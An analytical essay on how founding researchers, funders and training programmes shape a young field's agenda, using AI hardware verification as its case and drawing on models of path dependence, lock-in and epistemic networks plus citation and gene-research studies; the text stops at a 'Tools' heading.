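# How the first researchers, funders and training programmes shape the research agenda of a young technical safety field

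## What it means for a field's founders to fix its agenda

Every research field begins with a few people who decide, often informally, what to work on. Historians, sociologists and economists of science disagree about how much those first decisions matter. A field might end up studying much the same things whoever began it, or its first researchers, funders and training programmes might set an agenda that later generations find hard to change. The answer has practical importance for anyone building a field deliberately, because they can choose how it starts.

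AI hardware verification is at that stage in 2026. Its researchers look for technical ways to check what AI chips and data centres are doing without trusting the operator, so that rival companies or states could agree on limits and know whether the other side kept to them. The field is small. Perrigo (2026), in *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race*, described "a small group of engineers". The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, initiated a planning workshop in Berkeley. About 40 people came and left in rough agreement on a first system to build, according to the post *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*. A workshop in May 2026 drew more than 100 researchers and engineers, but it also covered neighbouring subjects, according to the organisers' summary, *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026).

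Early funding was also modest. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a survey of technical options, puts grants for one family of chip designs at $4.1 million in 2024. Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors, then planned to award between $2 million and $10 million through a single call, *New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)*.

Whoever funds the field next has to decide how strongly to direct its research. Cankaya's (2026) working draft, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, aims to recommend what the field should focus on. It argues that people working under tight timelines have to place some strategic bets, and that the lack of a shared vision is holding the field back, since clear goals help with hiring and fundraising. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* takes the opposite view. Amodo, an engineering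 firm that builds verification prototypes and so has a stake in the field's growth, wants many more teams to draw up their own designs, with "radical optionality" as the goal. In practice the two sides are closer, because Amodo's own pilot and Cankaya's design both combine network taps, which record traffic inside a data centre, with recomputation, in which a checker runs a sample of the declared work again and compares the results.

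On 1 December, Lui (2026) warned in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* against putting most of the field's technical and political effort into proving that chips only run approved models and train no new ones. Another approach would be to check that training stays within agreed limits. Lui thinks this is probably harder, but it would let some training continue.

Much of this disagreement depends on estimates of how soon governments will want a working system and how hard it will be to change course once people have built careers and equipment around a particular design. The history of other fields can help with the second estimate.

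### The terms, and a school class that needs an app

A *research agenda* is the set of questions a field treats as worth answering and the methods it accepts for answering them. The *founding cohort* is everyone active as a researcher, funder or teacher before the field has settled journals, courses or jobs. The cohort's boundaries are unclear. Amodo dates the verification field to a paper that appeared a month before the language model GPT-3, which would make the field six years old. But the field still recruits through hackathons and blog posts, so its founding period is hardly over.

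Suppose the parents of a new school class need a way to message each other, and three of them pick an app on the first evening. Everyone else joins because those three are there, and each arrival gives the next family more reason to join, which economists call increasing returns. The result shows *path dependence*, meaning that it depends on the order of early events. If three other parents had spoken first, the class would be using a different app. Path dependence alone doesn't make anyone worse off, since the two apps may be equally good.

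*Lock-in* is path dependence strong enough that a group keeps its early choice even though it knows of a better one, or could find one with reasonable effort. The parents all know that another app works better, but they stay because no family gains by moving alone. *Premature convergence* is settling on one option before anybody has tried the others well enough to rule them out, as the parents may have done on the first evening. Either can happen without the other, because parents who choose hastily sometimes pick a good app, and parents who choose carefully can still get stuck with theirs when it gets worse.

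### What can persist

People who say that founders fixed a field's agenda may mean its questions, its methods, or its people and institutions. In AI verification, one question is whether a data centre trained a model that its operator did not declare. Recomputation is a method, as is a zero-knowledge proof, which uses cryptography to show that someone did a computation correctly without revealing anything else about it. The people and institutions are the firms, institutes, funders and mentors, along with any posts and courses they leave behind.

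A field's questions, instruments and institutions can change independently. Astronomers still ask how far away the stars are, though their instruments have been completely replaced. The American charity now called the March of Dimes began as a campaign against polio and turned to birth defects once vaccines had brought polio under control.

In *Emerging Search Regimes*, Heimeriks and Leydesdorff (2011) draw a related distinction for biotechnology, genomics and nanotechnology between the local laboratory with its skills and equipment, the published literature, and the field's dealings with industry and government. They expect each to have its own path dependence. In genetics, their example, publications show a strong and stable identity while laboratory tools diverge. Their figures also show how much a field's apparent persistence depends on what one counts. The number of countries with authors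 publishing in the core biotechnology journals was 45 in both 1998 and 2008, but over that decade the United States' share of the papers fell from about 39 to 31 per cent, and China's rose from a little over 1 per cent to about 5.

In a safety field, a lasting method deserves more suspicion than a lasting question, because chips and attackers change. The field exists to answer its founding questions, so keeping them may be no loss, though founders can also pose them too narrowly, as Lui fears.

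### How founders exert influence

Founding researchers write the first lists of problems and later the textbooks, and they review everyone else's work. Much of a problem list's effect comes from what it rules out. In a working draft, Cankaya asks for a system that fits existing AI hardware, costs less than 10 per cent as much as the hardware it monitors and ideally less than 1 per cent, and takes weeks or months to deploy. Anyone who accepts those requirements rules out designs that need new chips and treats zero-knowledge proofs as a backup until they mature. The requirements make sense if an agreement may come soon, but a student who reads them in ten years may take them for facts about the problem rather than guesses about timing. Cankaya does invite objections, with questions to the reader throughout the draft. The field also has few reviewers. Cankaya thanks three people in particular,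 and it is a good sign in a field this size that one of them, Mauricio Baker of the research institute RAND, outlined a rival approach at the May workshop that could avoid the retrofitting Cankaya's design requires.

Funders decide which problems people can be paid to work on. Longview's call covered hardware-enabled mechanisms, which Longview Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)* defines as modifications to AI hardware or to the software that runs on it. That definition suits people who want to change the chip better than people who want to measure a building's power draw from outside. Still, a funder's category does not bind everybody. The $4.1 million of 2024 went to guarantees that sit with the chip, but the participants at Berkeley settled on devices separate from it. Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, leaves the method more open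 in its *Navigators Incubator*. It lists compute verification among the problems for which it wants an "owner", names no preferred design, and offers to match a person's salary, up to a cap, for between six months and two years while they work out a plan. But it seeks people with a background in areas such as national-security cyber work, machine-learning security or the AI and hardware industries. They bring the methods they are used to, so a funder can shape a field's methods without naming one.

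Training programmes influence a field's agenda through the mentors newcomers meet and the exercises they start on. MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety research with experienced mentors, has a stream run from Lucid Computing, a start-up that develops verification mechanisms. One project on MATS's *Lucid Computing* page is to extend an existing scheme for proving a chip's location and identity, and to study how that scheme fails. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that also published Cankaya's paper, suggests quite different exercises in its research fellowship announcement. A fellow might look for physical signals that distinguish AI training from other heavy computing when the operator is trying to hide it, or search the history of arms control for measures that could help distrustful states cooperate on halting AI development. Two equally talented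 beginners could leave these programmes with different skills and different ideas of what the field is for. This influence may well outlast that of funders, since a grant ends after a year or two and a researcher can go on using a first method for a whole career.

In a field this small, the channels of influence run through the same few organisations. MIRI both publishes recommendations and trains fellows. The organisers of the May workshop offered research grants alongside it, and their summary advertised jobs at Amodo, Lucid and RAND. This makes it hard to tell afterwards which channel shaped the agenda.

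### Telling lock-in from a good choice

A field's early research agenda may persist because it was a good choice or because the field is stuck with it, so a claim of lock-in needs more evidence than persistence alone. Chemists, for example, still use the periodic table more than 150 years after Mendeleev because it works.

Anyone who claims that founders fixed a field's agenda has to name a *neglected alternative*, a particular question or method that the field could have taken up but mostly did not. It isn't enough to say that the founders might have done something else, because that is true of every field.

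Anyone claiming that founders fixed a field's agenda also has to find a *barrier*, something other than its merits that kept an alternative out. Grant calls may have excluded it, reviewers may have rejected it unread, or no course may have taught the skills it needed. Dropping an alternative because a fair trial gave poor results does not count as a barrier.

There must also be *a sign that the alternative was worth pursuing*. Outsiders may have made it work later, a neighbouring field may have relied on it, or people with no stake in it may have rated it highly at the time. This is usually the hardest part to supply, because an idea that nobody worked on has no results. Hindsight has the opposite effect, making every late success look obvious. A fair judge accepts modest signs but still requires some.

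Lui's worry meets only part of the test. There is a plausible case for the alternative, verification of training, because it would permit limits short of a full stop, but there is no barrier to pursuing it. At the May workshop, two research groups discussed cryptographic proofs that could cover the amount of computation used in training, and participants raised the assurance of training as a direction for further work. Lui therefore describes a risk of premature convergence, which would become lock-in only if the field later tried to change direction and could not.

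### Why a small safety field may behave differently

Much of what scholars know about early choices comes from ordinary science, where a field has many laboratories, several funders and decades to correct a mistake. Small technical safety fields lack most of these advantages.

Young technical safety fields have few people. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, most of the specific problems on its list were receiving little or no work in early 2025. When only one person works on a problem, that person's favourite method becomes the field's method. But a small field is easier to redirect. The Berkeley post describes verification as a field where one person with the right skills can "move the needle", so one person could presumably also reverse its direction.

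Young technical safety fields have few funders. A biologist whose proposal fails at one agency can rewrite it for another. A researcher whose approach to chip verification does not appeal to two or three philanthropies may have nowhere else to apply, and the idea may then be dropped even though nobody has judged it wrong.

Deadlines also make premature convergence harder to diagnose. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, 2026) draws on the history of nuclear weapons verification to urge that technical work start now, even if a political opening seems unlikely. That could be a reason to explore widely while there is time, or to have one thing ready. If negotiators sit down in two years, an adequate working system will help them more than an unfinished excellent one. Early agreement that would plainly be a mistake in astronomy can therefore be a sensible compromise here.

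The lack of feedback may matter most. Bridge engineers learn from bridges that fall, but no international agreement has yet used an AI verification system, so no state has tried to cheat one. Even if one did, a successful cheat would look the same as compliance. Cankaya's working draft adds that attackers could rehearse in secret on a replica. Testing is a partial substitute. According to Amodo, Lucid runs a test site where a government-funded team attacks verification mechanisms and publishes the results, including failures. These tests will expose a bad design, but they cannot show that a design nobody built would have worked better.

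### The kinds of evidence

Formal models can show the conditions under which an early choice sticks and those under which a group does better to disagree for longer, but not whether any real field met them.

Publication records let researchers trace a whole field over many decades. In *Decoding Segregation*, Netto, Krenz and colleagues (2024) examined 10,754 documents on social segregation from 1913 to 2022. They found path dependence in how the research developed, but also rapid growth in the variety of forms of segregation studied, 804 in all. This suggests that early topics can influence a field without preventing new ones from emerging. However, the study included only work in English. Publication records also contain only published work, so they are most likely to miss the alternatives a field neglected.

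Natural experiments come closer to establishing cause. Researchers compare people affected by an outside event, such as the death of a leading scientist or a sudden change in funding, with similar people who were not. The method needs many scientists and many such events, so it suits large fields. How far its results apply to a field of forty people is a matter of judgement.

Case histories are better at finding barriers, because a historian can follow one rejected idea through letters and committee minutes. They are prone to selection bias, because historians seldom study fields that disappeared quietly. AI safety is the field most similar to hardware verification, and the two share some funders and training programmes. AI safety is also young, so nobody can yet say which of its early choices will last for decades.

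## Models of how early choices persist and when early agreement is a mistake

Formal models of early choice are either popularity models or learning models. Economists have mostly built popularity models, which explain how an early choice lasts when people join an option because others already have, whatever its merits. Philosophers of science have mostly built learning models, which explain how honest, sensible researchers can test two methods and still agree on the worse one.

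### Two equally good topics

Suppose a new field has two topics, A and B, equally worth studying, with one paper on each. Every newcomer writes one paper, choosing a topic with probability equal to its share of the papers so far, perhaps because supervisors and datasets are available in that proportion. Mathematicians call this a Pólya urn, because it works like drawing a ball at random from an urn and putting it back with another of the same colour.

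The first newcomer is equally likely to pick either topic. If she picks A, it then has two of the three papers, so the second newcomer joins it with probability 2/3. After two newcomers, the papers are therefore split 3–1 in A's favour with probability 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. By symmetry, 1–3 has the same probability, which leaves 1/3 for 2–2. After three newcomers there are four possible splits, each with probability 1/4, and all possible splits remain equally likely however large the field grows. A's share eventually settles near a value that is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. There is a one in five chance that one of the topics ends up with more than 90 per cent of the papers.

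If a field starts with three papers on A and one on B, A's final share behaves like the largest of three numbers picked at random between 0 and 1. B ends with the majority only if all three numbers fall below a half, which happens one time in eight. A ends with the majority the other 87.5 per cent of the time.

In the urn model, early funding also has much more effect than later funding. A funder who pays for two extra papers on A when there is one on each topic raises A's chance of ending ahead from 50 to 87.5 per cent. Two extra papers when there are already 50 on each raise it only to about 58 per cent. If real fields work anything like this, a founding cohort has influence far out of proportion to its size.

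Both topics survive in the urn model, though. B keeps attracting newcomers, and if A starts three to one ahead, its share stays at 75 per cent on average. History sets the proportions without eliminating either topic, so the model shows path dependence without lock-in.

### From an early lead to a monopoly

For one topic to take over, newcomers have to favour the larger topic by more than its share. If they choose in proportion to the square of each topic's number of papers, a lead of three to one attracts 90 per cent of newcomers instead of 75, and eventually every newcomer joins the same topic. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) reports the general result from a theorem by the economist Brian Arthur and colleagues. If increasing returns have no upper limit, one option's share tends to 100 per cent with certainty, but nobody can predict at the start which option it will be.

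*On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) gives a possible reason for this behaviour. In its model, two types of adopter with opposite tastes arrive in random order and choose between two technologies. The model fits a research field quite well. Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of all students prefer topic A and half prefer topic B. Each student values the preferred topic at 10 and the other at 6, plus 1 for every person already working on that topic, since colleagues bring tools and advice.

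At first everyone follows their own taste, and the gap in numbers between the topics moves up and down at random. But once A is five people ahead, a student who prefers B gets 6 + 5 = 11 from joining A, against 10 from B, so everyone chooses A from then on. With these numbers, one topic takes over after 25 newcomers on average, and the two topics are equally likely to win. Half of all later students then work on the topic they like less, even though every student has chosen sensibly.

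Crowding has the opposite effect. If each extra person makes a topic less attractive, newcomers switch to whichever topic is behind, and the split stays close to even. Arthur also found that two technologies can share the market if the gains from popularity level off. Research probably contains some of both effects. Good questions get used up, and it is harder to make the tenth paper on a question original. But a shared method tends to become more useful as people write software, courses and standards for it. A founding cohort's methods should therefore be harder to replace than its questions, although that is a guess from the models.

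Popularity can lead a whole group to choose the worse option. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) gives an example in which the first adopter gets a payoff of 10 from technology A and 4 from technology B. Both improve with use, but B improves faster and would be better than A if each had more than 30 adopters. The first adopter chooses A, which makes A even more attractive to the next, so nobody adopts B. Once A is established, a small subsidy for B will not help, because it would have to close the whole gap in payoffs. Arthur suggested that a central authority might instead pay people to explore promising but less popular paths.

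David's example is the typewriter keyboard. Christopher Sholes, a printer in Milwaukee, rearranged the keys to stop the type bars of his machine from jamming, and Remington began making it in 1873. At the start of the 1880s there can't have been many more than 5,000 such machines in the United States. Rival designs soon eliminated the jamming, and some had a more sensible layout. But the inventors of touch typing, which appeared in the late 1880s, adapted it to Remington's keyboard. Between 1895 and 1905 the main rival makers began to offer that layout too.

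David attributes the outcome to three conditions: keyboards and typists' skills were only useful together, a layout became cheaper to use as more people learned it, and learning was hard to undo. Manufacturers could rearrange keys cheaply, but trained typists could not easily retrain, so manufacturers fitted their machines to the typists' existing skills. Research fields have similar dependencies, since laboratories buy equipment their staff can use and students learn to use whatever the laboratories have. In a young field, the training of the first few dozen people may be the hardest thing to change later.

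### Whether inferior standards survive

David believed the world had standardised on the wrong keyboard. He cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s, in which the gains from retraining typists repaid the cost within ten days. They were retrained on a rival layout that August Dvorak and a colleague had patented in 1932. In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis re-examined the evidence and found almost none that the standard keyboard was worse. According to the blog post *Battle of the Keys* (Jane Takes On History, 2021), Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan later ran laboratory experiments to look for markets that stayed with an inferior product, and found none.

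In a later paper, *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis distinguish three situations that are often confused. An early choice may last and do no harm, as with two equally good topics. It may turn out badly for reasons nobody could have known at the time, which is regrettable but not a mistake. Or it may persist even though people knew, or could have known, of a better option and switching would have been worthwhile, which they call a remediable error. Lock-in is worth worrying about only in this last case.

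They think remediable errors are rare, because anyone who knows of a better standard can make money by moving people to it, for instance by buying the rights and subsidising the first users. Their main example is home video. Sony's Betamax reached the market in 1975, and RCA began selling the rival VHS format in the United States two years later. VHS tapes held more, which suited people who wanted to record a whole film or a football game. By mid-1979 VHS was outselling Betamax by more than two to one, despite Betamax's early lead.

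The point about switching costs also applies to research. If 40 people would each need a year to retrain, staying with the old method is a mistake only if the new one would save the field more than 40 person-years of work. Much of what looks like conservatism in older fields may simply reflect these switching costs.

The claim that somebody will profit from the correction is much weaker for a young safety field. Sony and its rivals could expect a return on the video formats they owned, but nobody owns the question of whether a data centre trained an undeclared model, and a philanthropist who moves researchers to a better question earns no return. Customers also quickly noticed when a tape was too short for the film, whereas users of a bad verification scheme might never learn that someone had cheated it. Liebowitz and Margolis make a good case that markets often escape from early choices,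 but a small field that depends on grants lacks most of the means of escape they describe.

### How honest researchers can agree on the worse method

The adopters in these models don't have to find out which option is better. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), the philosopher Kevin Zollman asked what happens when researchers do have to find out and report every result truthfully. He begins with four medical researchers and a new treatment that may be better or worse than the familiar one. They initially put the probability that it is better at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. Each uses the treatment that seems more likely to be better, so the last two try the new one and the first two stay with the old.

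Suppose the new treatment is better, but both trials go slightly against it. Zollman assumes that such a result has a probability of 0.4 if the treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse. When all four hear about both trials, they revise their beliefs by Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on evidence. Their probabilities fall to about 0.18, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.46. All are now below a half, so nobody uses the new treatment. Further work on the old treatment reveals nothing about the new one, so the group never returns to the better option. The chance of two such trials is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 per cent.

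If the most optimistic researcher had known only her own trial's result, and not her colleague's, her probability would have fallen to about 0.56. She would then have run another trial, which might have helped the whole group find the truth.

Zollman then simulated larger groups over many rounds, using three kinds of network: a ring, in which each researcher sees only the results of two neighbours; a complete network, in which everyone sees all the results; and a wheel, which is a ring with one member whose results everyone sees. He ran each network 10,000 times at various sizes. At every size, the ring was the most likely to settle on the better method and the complete network the least likely. With ten researchers, and a new method that works 50.1 per cent of the time against 50 per cent for the old one, the ring settles on the better method in about 97 per cent of runs and the complete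 network in about 89 per cent.

The complete network reached agreement much faster. Good results reached everyone at once, but so did a run of unlucky ones. In groups of six, disappointing results made about four times as many people change method in the complete network as in the most reliable network. When only one person was still using the new method, the complete network was almost three times as likely to lose that person in the next round. Zollman then tested every possible network of three to six people and found that more links generally led to faster agreement and more mistakes.

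In 2010 he added researchers who start with very firm beliefs. Stubborn researchers keep using a method through a few bad results, and groups of them were most reliable when the network was complete. Stubborn researchers who heard little from each other often failed to agree, even after 10,000 rounds. On this account, a group needs disagreement that lasts long enough for fair tests and then ends.

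Zollman's historical example is peptic ulcers. Some researchers had suspected bacteria since 1875, while others blamed excess stomach acid. In 1954 the gastroenterologist E. D. Palmer examined biopsies from more than 1,000 patients and found no bacteria living in the stomach, but he had used a stain that shows the relevant species poorly. Most researchers then dropped the bacterial idea. John Lykoudis, a Greek doctor who treated ulcers with antibiotics from 1958, could not get his results published, and the authorities eventually fined him. Robin Warren saw the bacteria in 1979, and his colleague Barry Marshall later drank a solution of them, fell ill and cured himself with antibiotics. The two shared a Nobel Prize in 2005. Zollman thinks each scientist behaved reasonably, but too many of them believed one convincing study.

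Later work on the history suggests that researchers had already given up on the bacterial hypothesis before Palmer published, in which case his paper can't have caused them to abandon it. It also suggests that other clear examples of harm from too much communication may be hard to find. So the best-known case shows how long a field can neglect a correct idea, but it is poor evidence that too much communication caused the neglect.

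### When the effect disappears

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) repeats Zollman's simulations over a much wider range of conditions. Zollman had set the two methods' success rates at 50 and 50.1 per cent. With ten researchers each running 1,000 trials per round, the ring's advantage fell below two percentage points when the better method worked 51 per cent of the time. At 52.5 per cent, the ring had no advantage and was slower.

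Larger groups hardly benefited from sparser communication either. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, the complete network reached the right answer in 99.12 per cent of runs and the ring in 100 per cent. But the ring took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the complete network, and few people would accept that delay for a gain of less than one percentage point. The accuracy benefit of sparser communication grew when each researcher ran fewer trials, because small samples are misleading more often.

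Sparse communication therefore helps only when learning is difficult because there are few researchers, little data, and methods of nearly equal quality. Rosenstock and colleagues conclude that people should worry less about the effect in real science. That is less reassuring for a young safety field than for biology. AI verification has few researchers and, with no agreement yet in force, very little data about what works against a determined cheat. Nobody knows whether its rival designs are close in quality. If they are, the field is in the narrow range where early consensus is risky. The risk of settling on the worse method is greatest when the methods are nearly equal, but the mistake also matters least then, because they do nearly the same job.

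That does not mean organisers should hold fewer workshops. Rosenstock and colleagues point out that it would be odd to share less data exactly when data is scarce. They prefer to have some researchers keep testing the less popular method, or to demand more evidence before anyone drops it, both of which let everyone see all the results. They also discuss a related model by Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman, in which each researcher sometimes tries the method that currently looks worse. When researchers do this often enough, the complete network does better than the ring.

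Experiments with people give some support to the idea that groups can do better with fewer links between members. Angere and Olsson (2016) reviewed four studies, from fields including social psychology and economics, in which many links made groups perform worse. In one experiment that Rosenstock and colleagues cite, people searched a space for high payoffs, and the less connected groups seemed to do better when the search was hard.

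More recent modelling has moved away from any general rule. *Better than Best* found that simulated groups whose members copied a randomly chosen solution better than their own sometimes did better than groups whose members always copied the best one. Copying the best solution leads everyone to the same one, while looser copying keeps different solutions in use for longer. Zollman's (2025) review of research on networks and belief says there is no simple relationship between them, because the type of problem and the make-up of the community can reverse the result. These models therefore don't justify a funder in favouring either a tight community or a scattered one.

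### Keeping people on the less popular approach

A group may do best with some of its members on the approach that looks worse, yet each member would rather work on the one that looks better. The philosopher Philip Kitcher called this the problem of the division of cognitive labour in 1990, and argued that competition for credit could solve it. Suppose ten chemists all use the favoured method, which has a 70 per cent chance of solving their problem, and whoever solves it gets the prize. Each has a 7 per cent chance of winning. A chemist who moves alone to a method with only a 15 per cent chance of working more than doubles her prospects, and her leaving hardly reduces the favoured method's chance of success. Scientists who want credit will therefore spread out across methods when scientists who cared only about truth would not. Zollman objects that this requires scientists to pursue theories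 they think are false. A bigger difficulty for a small safety field is that prizes only work if everybody can see when someone has solved the problem, and in AI verification it is hard to say what would count as a solution. How many rival projects a funder should pay for is a related question, but the answer also depends on costs.

James March, a theorist of organisations, gave the choice its best-known names in 1991. *Exploitation* means improving what an organisation already does well, and *exploration* means trying things that may not work. Exploitation brings results sooner and more reliably, so organisations that learn from results drift towards it even when they would gain from exploring more. March also simulated an organisation whose members learn its official beliefs while it learns from members whose beliefs are more accurate than its own. When members took on the official beliefs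 quickly, everyone soon agreed, and whatever the dissenters had known was lost. The organisation ended up with more accurate beliefs when members learned more slowly, and also when it had a moderate flow of new recruits, who knew less on average than the people they replaced but knew different things. A training programme that teaches newcomers the field's current view very efficiently therefore risks losing what they know that the field does not, and fellows from other disciplines are most useful before they have learned that view.

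### What the models leave out

All of these models fix the options in advance. Zollman's researchers know from the start that there are two methods, and Arthur's adopters know the two technologies. But a young field may be neglecting an option that nobody has thought of, and no rule for dividing people between known options will produce a new one. Real methods can also be combined. Amodo's pilot and Cankaya's design both use network taps and recomputation together, which a model can't represent if the group must choose one or the other.

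Arthur's model leaves out uncertainty about how good a technology is, and Zollman's leaves out improvement with use, but real research involves both. Liebowitz and Margolis describe a 1991 model by Robin Cowan in which every trial both improves a technology and reveals more about it, and the worse technology can still win. This makes a neglected option very hard to judge, because it has never had the work that might have made it good. Arthur thinks steam cars might have been better than petrol cars if engineers had developed them properly. Liebowitz and Margolis argue that nobody can prove or refute a similar claim about electric cars, because it depends on what people would have learned in a history that never happened. They are right about the logic, but a field can partly escape the problem by funding a modest trial of the neglected method now, while a trial is still cheap.

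The researchers in Zollman's model also report everything, including their failures. Companies with a product to sell may not, and people in security work sometimes have good reasons not to disclose a failure. Rosenstock and colleagues mention a model by Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner in which some members are only trying to win the others over to their view. More connected groups did better in that model, the reverse of Zollman's result. A field whose main designs come from firms that hope to sell them may therefore need more open communication.

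The models can't show which of these conditions a real field meets. In Zollman's simulations, raising the better method's success rate from 50.1 to 52.5 per cent removed the ring's advantage, and researchers in a young field don't know how well their methods work nearly that precisely.

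## What publication records show about early topics

Popularity models are easier to test than learning models. Databases hold millions of papers with dates and reference lists, but few scientists leave a record of how strongly they believed something in a given year. Citations show which earlier papers authors mention. Counting the papers on each topic comes closer to measuring an agenda because it shows what people work on, but it requires a reliable list of topics, which few fields have.

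### The advantage of being first

In 1976 Derek de Solla Price proposed a model of citation that works much like the urn. Authors cite earlier papers in proportion to the citations those papers already have, plus a constant that allows uncited papers to be cited too. Newman (2008), in *The first-mover advantage in scientific publication*, used the model to predict how citations depend on a paper's date. If t is the paper's place in the order of publication, from 0 for the field's first paper to 1 for its latest, the average number of citations is r × (t^(−1/(α−1)) − 1), where r is the constant and α describes how unequally citations are spread. Newman estimated r and α from the overall spread of citations, ignoring dates, so the papers' dates could be used to test the prediction. With the values that fit research on networks (r = 6.38 and α = 2.28), a paper one-twentieth of the way through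 the sequence should have about 60 citations and one at the halfway point fewer than five, regardless of their content.

Newman tested this on 2,407 papers about network theory in physics from June 1998 to June 2008. The first tenth of the papers averaged 101 citations each, the second tenth 26, and the latest tenth 0.08. The newest papers had had little time to collect citations. The second tenth came out only a little after the first, so age can't explain the gap between those two. Papers on strange matter, a topic in particle physics, fitted the model over 24 years, apart from a late burst of citations to work from around 2000.

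The model failed for research on neural stem cells in adult animals, where citations rose roughly in line with a paper's age and the first papers gained no extra advantage. Newman attributes this to the work never becoming a separate field, because the researchers belonged to a larger community studying neural stem cells in general. Even in network theory, some later papers did well. A 2006 paper with 63 citations stood further above other papers of its date than the most-cited paper in the set, with 2,623 citations, stood above papers of its own date.

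Newman's way of collecting papers somewhat favoured the founders. He took five well-known early papers on networks and added every paper that cited them, so those five were certain to be heavily cited in his sample. The stem-cell result may still be useful for AI verification. Zero-knowledge proofs already have a large literature in cryptography, and cryptographers are unlikely to start citing the verification field's founders. Work on fitting data centres for inspection probably has less earlier literature, so its first papers could have more influence.

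Newman's data also can't show whether people cite early papers because they came first or because they are good. Fourie (2026), in *Testing for path dependence in economic history publications*, came closer to separating these two reasons by comparing articles of the same age. Every year from 2014 to 2026, Fourie and research assistants recorded the Google Scholar citations of articles in four economic history journals. For 1,262 articles published between 2012 and 2021, they had citation counts at two years and again at five or eight years.

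Among articles from the same journal and year, those with twice as many early citations had about 72 per cent more later citations (an elasticity of 0.78). This is partly because the later total includes the early citations. When Fourie counted only citations after the second year, the elasticity fell to 0.67. An article's topic, length, journal and authors explained only about a fifth of the variation in early citations, yet the unexplained part also strongly predicted later citations. Fourie compares two finance articles by the same author, published in the same journal in 2018. One had 4 citations after two years and 6 after eight, while the other went from 23 to 72.

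The unexplained part may be luck, or quality that no database records. Fourie's best evidence for luck is an article's position in the journal issue. Each place further back was associated with 5.4 per cent fewer early citations and 6.5 per cent fewer later ones. Editors put better-known authors slightly nearer the front, so position isn't random, but the pattern held after Fourie allowed for the authors' measured standing. Fourie concludes that early reception influences later reception without determining it, and says that this is not lock-in. In one example, from the keyboard debate itself, David's article is cited several times as often as Liebowitz and Margolis's critique, and the counts can't show whether that reflects a head start or a fair judgement.

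### When the best-known papers stop changing

In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, Chu and Evans (2021) analysed 90 million papers published from 1960 to 2014 in 241 subjects. For each subject, they measured how closely each year's ranking of the 50 most-cited papers matched the next year's. A rank correlation of 1 means the order did not change, and one near 0 means the two orders had little in common. The predicted correlation was 0.25 for a field publishing 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 for one publishing 100,000. In electrical engineering, the most-cited 1 per cent of papers received 8.6 per cent of citations when the field published about 10,000 papers a year and 16.7 per cent when it published 100,000.

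Chu and Evans think that overloaded readers judge a new paper by how it relates to well-known papers, and that when too many new ideas arrive at once, none can gain a following. *Disruptive papers in science are losing impact* (2023), which compares physics fields of different sizes, reports that papers that break with earlier work also get less attention in larger fields.

Age, rather than size, might explain the pattern. In their *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, Chu and Evans discuss the possibility that small new fields explore until they find a fruitful set of central papers, and then grow because of it. They find that size has an effect beyond that of the passage of time, but they can't rule this explanation out. A field can also keep advancing while its most famous papers stay the same. Molecular biology has advanced considerably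 since 1982, though its most-cited paper has been the same every year. That paper describes a way of measuring the amount of protein in a sample, which fits the guess, based on the models, that methods are harder to replace than questions.

A field of a hundred people might publish one or two hundred papers a year, far fewer than the 1,000 at the bottom of Chu and Evans's quoted range. Everyone in such a field can read almost everything, so an excess of papers can't be what keeps the same ones central. But the low correlation for small fields doesn't prove that they are open-minded, since a few extra citations can reorder a short list. More helpfully, Chu and Evans found that veteran scientists cited the famous papers more often as their field grew, and that the field's current size mattered much more than its size when they joined. This counts against the idea that a founding cohort's formative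 years determine which papers its members go on to cite. Researchers who want to replace a small field's central papers will probably find this easier before the field grows.

### The genes biologists keep returning to

Research on human genes is a much better test, because the genome is a nearly complete list of the possible topics. Biologists had a draft of the genome around 2000, and anyone could then see which genes nobody was studying.

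Isserlin, Bader and colleagues (2011), in *The human genome and drug discovery after a decade*, counted papers on families of related proteins. Their main example was the 518 human kinases, enzymes that switch other proteins on or off. The 50 kinases most popular in 2002 accounted for 84 per cent of kinase papers up to that year, 77 per cent from 2003 to 2008, and 74 per cent in 2009. The 300 least popular accounted for 5 per cent in 2009. Aled Edwards, one of the authors, has long urged biologists to study neglected proteins.

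The pattern also holds across the whole genome. Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues (2018) report in *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored* that scientists had published on only 16 per cent of genes by 1991, but those genes still accounted for 49 per cent of the literature in 2015. The number of papers on a gene up to 2010 predicted the number from 2011 to 2015 with a rank correlation of 0.84. Stoeger and colleagues estimate that, at the current pace, biologists will need at least another fifty years to study every gene properly.

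This doesn't yet show that founders made arbitrary choices. Stoeger and colleagues trained a model on 430 physical, chemical and biological properties of each gene, such as its length and how much of its product cells contain. The model predicted the number of papers on each gene from these properties alone, with a rank correlation of 0.64, and 15 of the properties did nearly as well as all 430. Many of the popular genes were the easiest to study with the methods of the time, so a different founding cohort would probably have picked many of the same ones. However, *Evolutionary and functional constraints structure human gene research visibility* points out that some measures of a gene's biology depend on how much research people have already done on it.

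A gene's research history still helps explain how much it is studied. The correlation rose to 0.75 when Stoeger and colleagues included the year of the first paper on each gene, and to 0.87 when they included the number of papers on the matching genes in animals such as mice and flies. Within families of closely related genes, the first gene on the family's list also tends to have more papers than the second. Biologists may have found the more important gene first, but that explanation is weaker here than it would be for unrelated genes because genes in a family are similar.

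#### Tools

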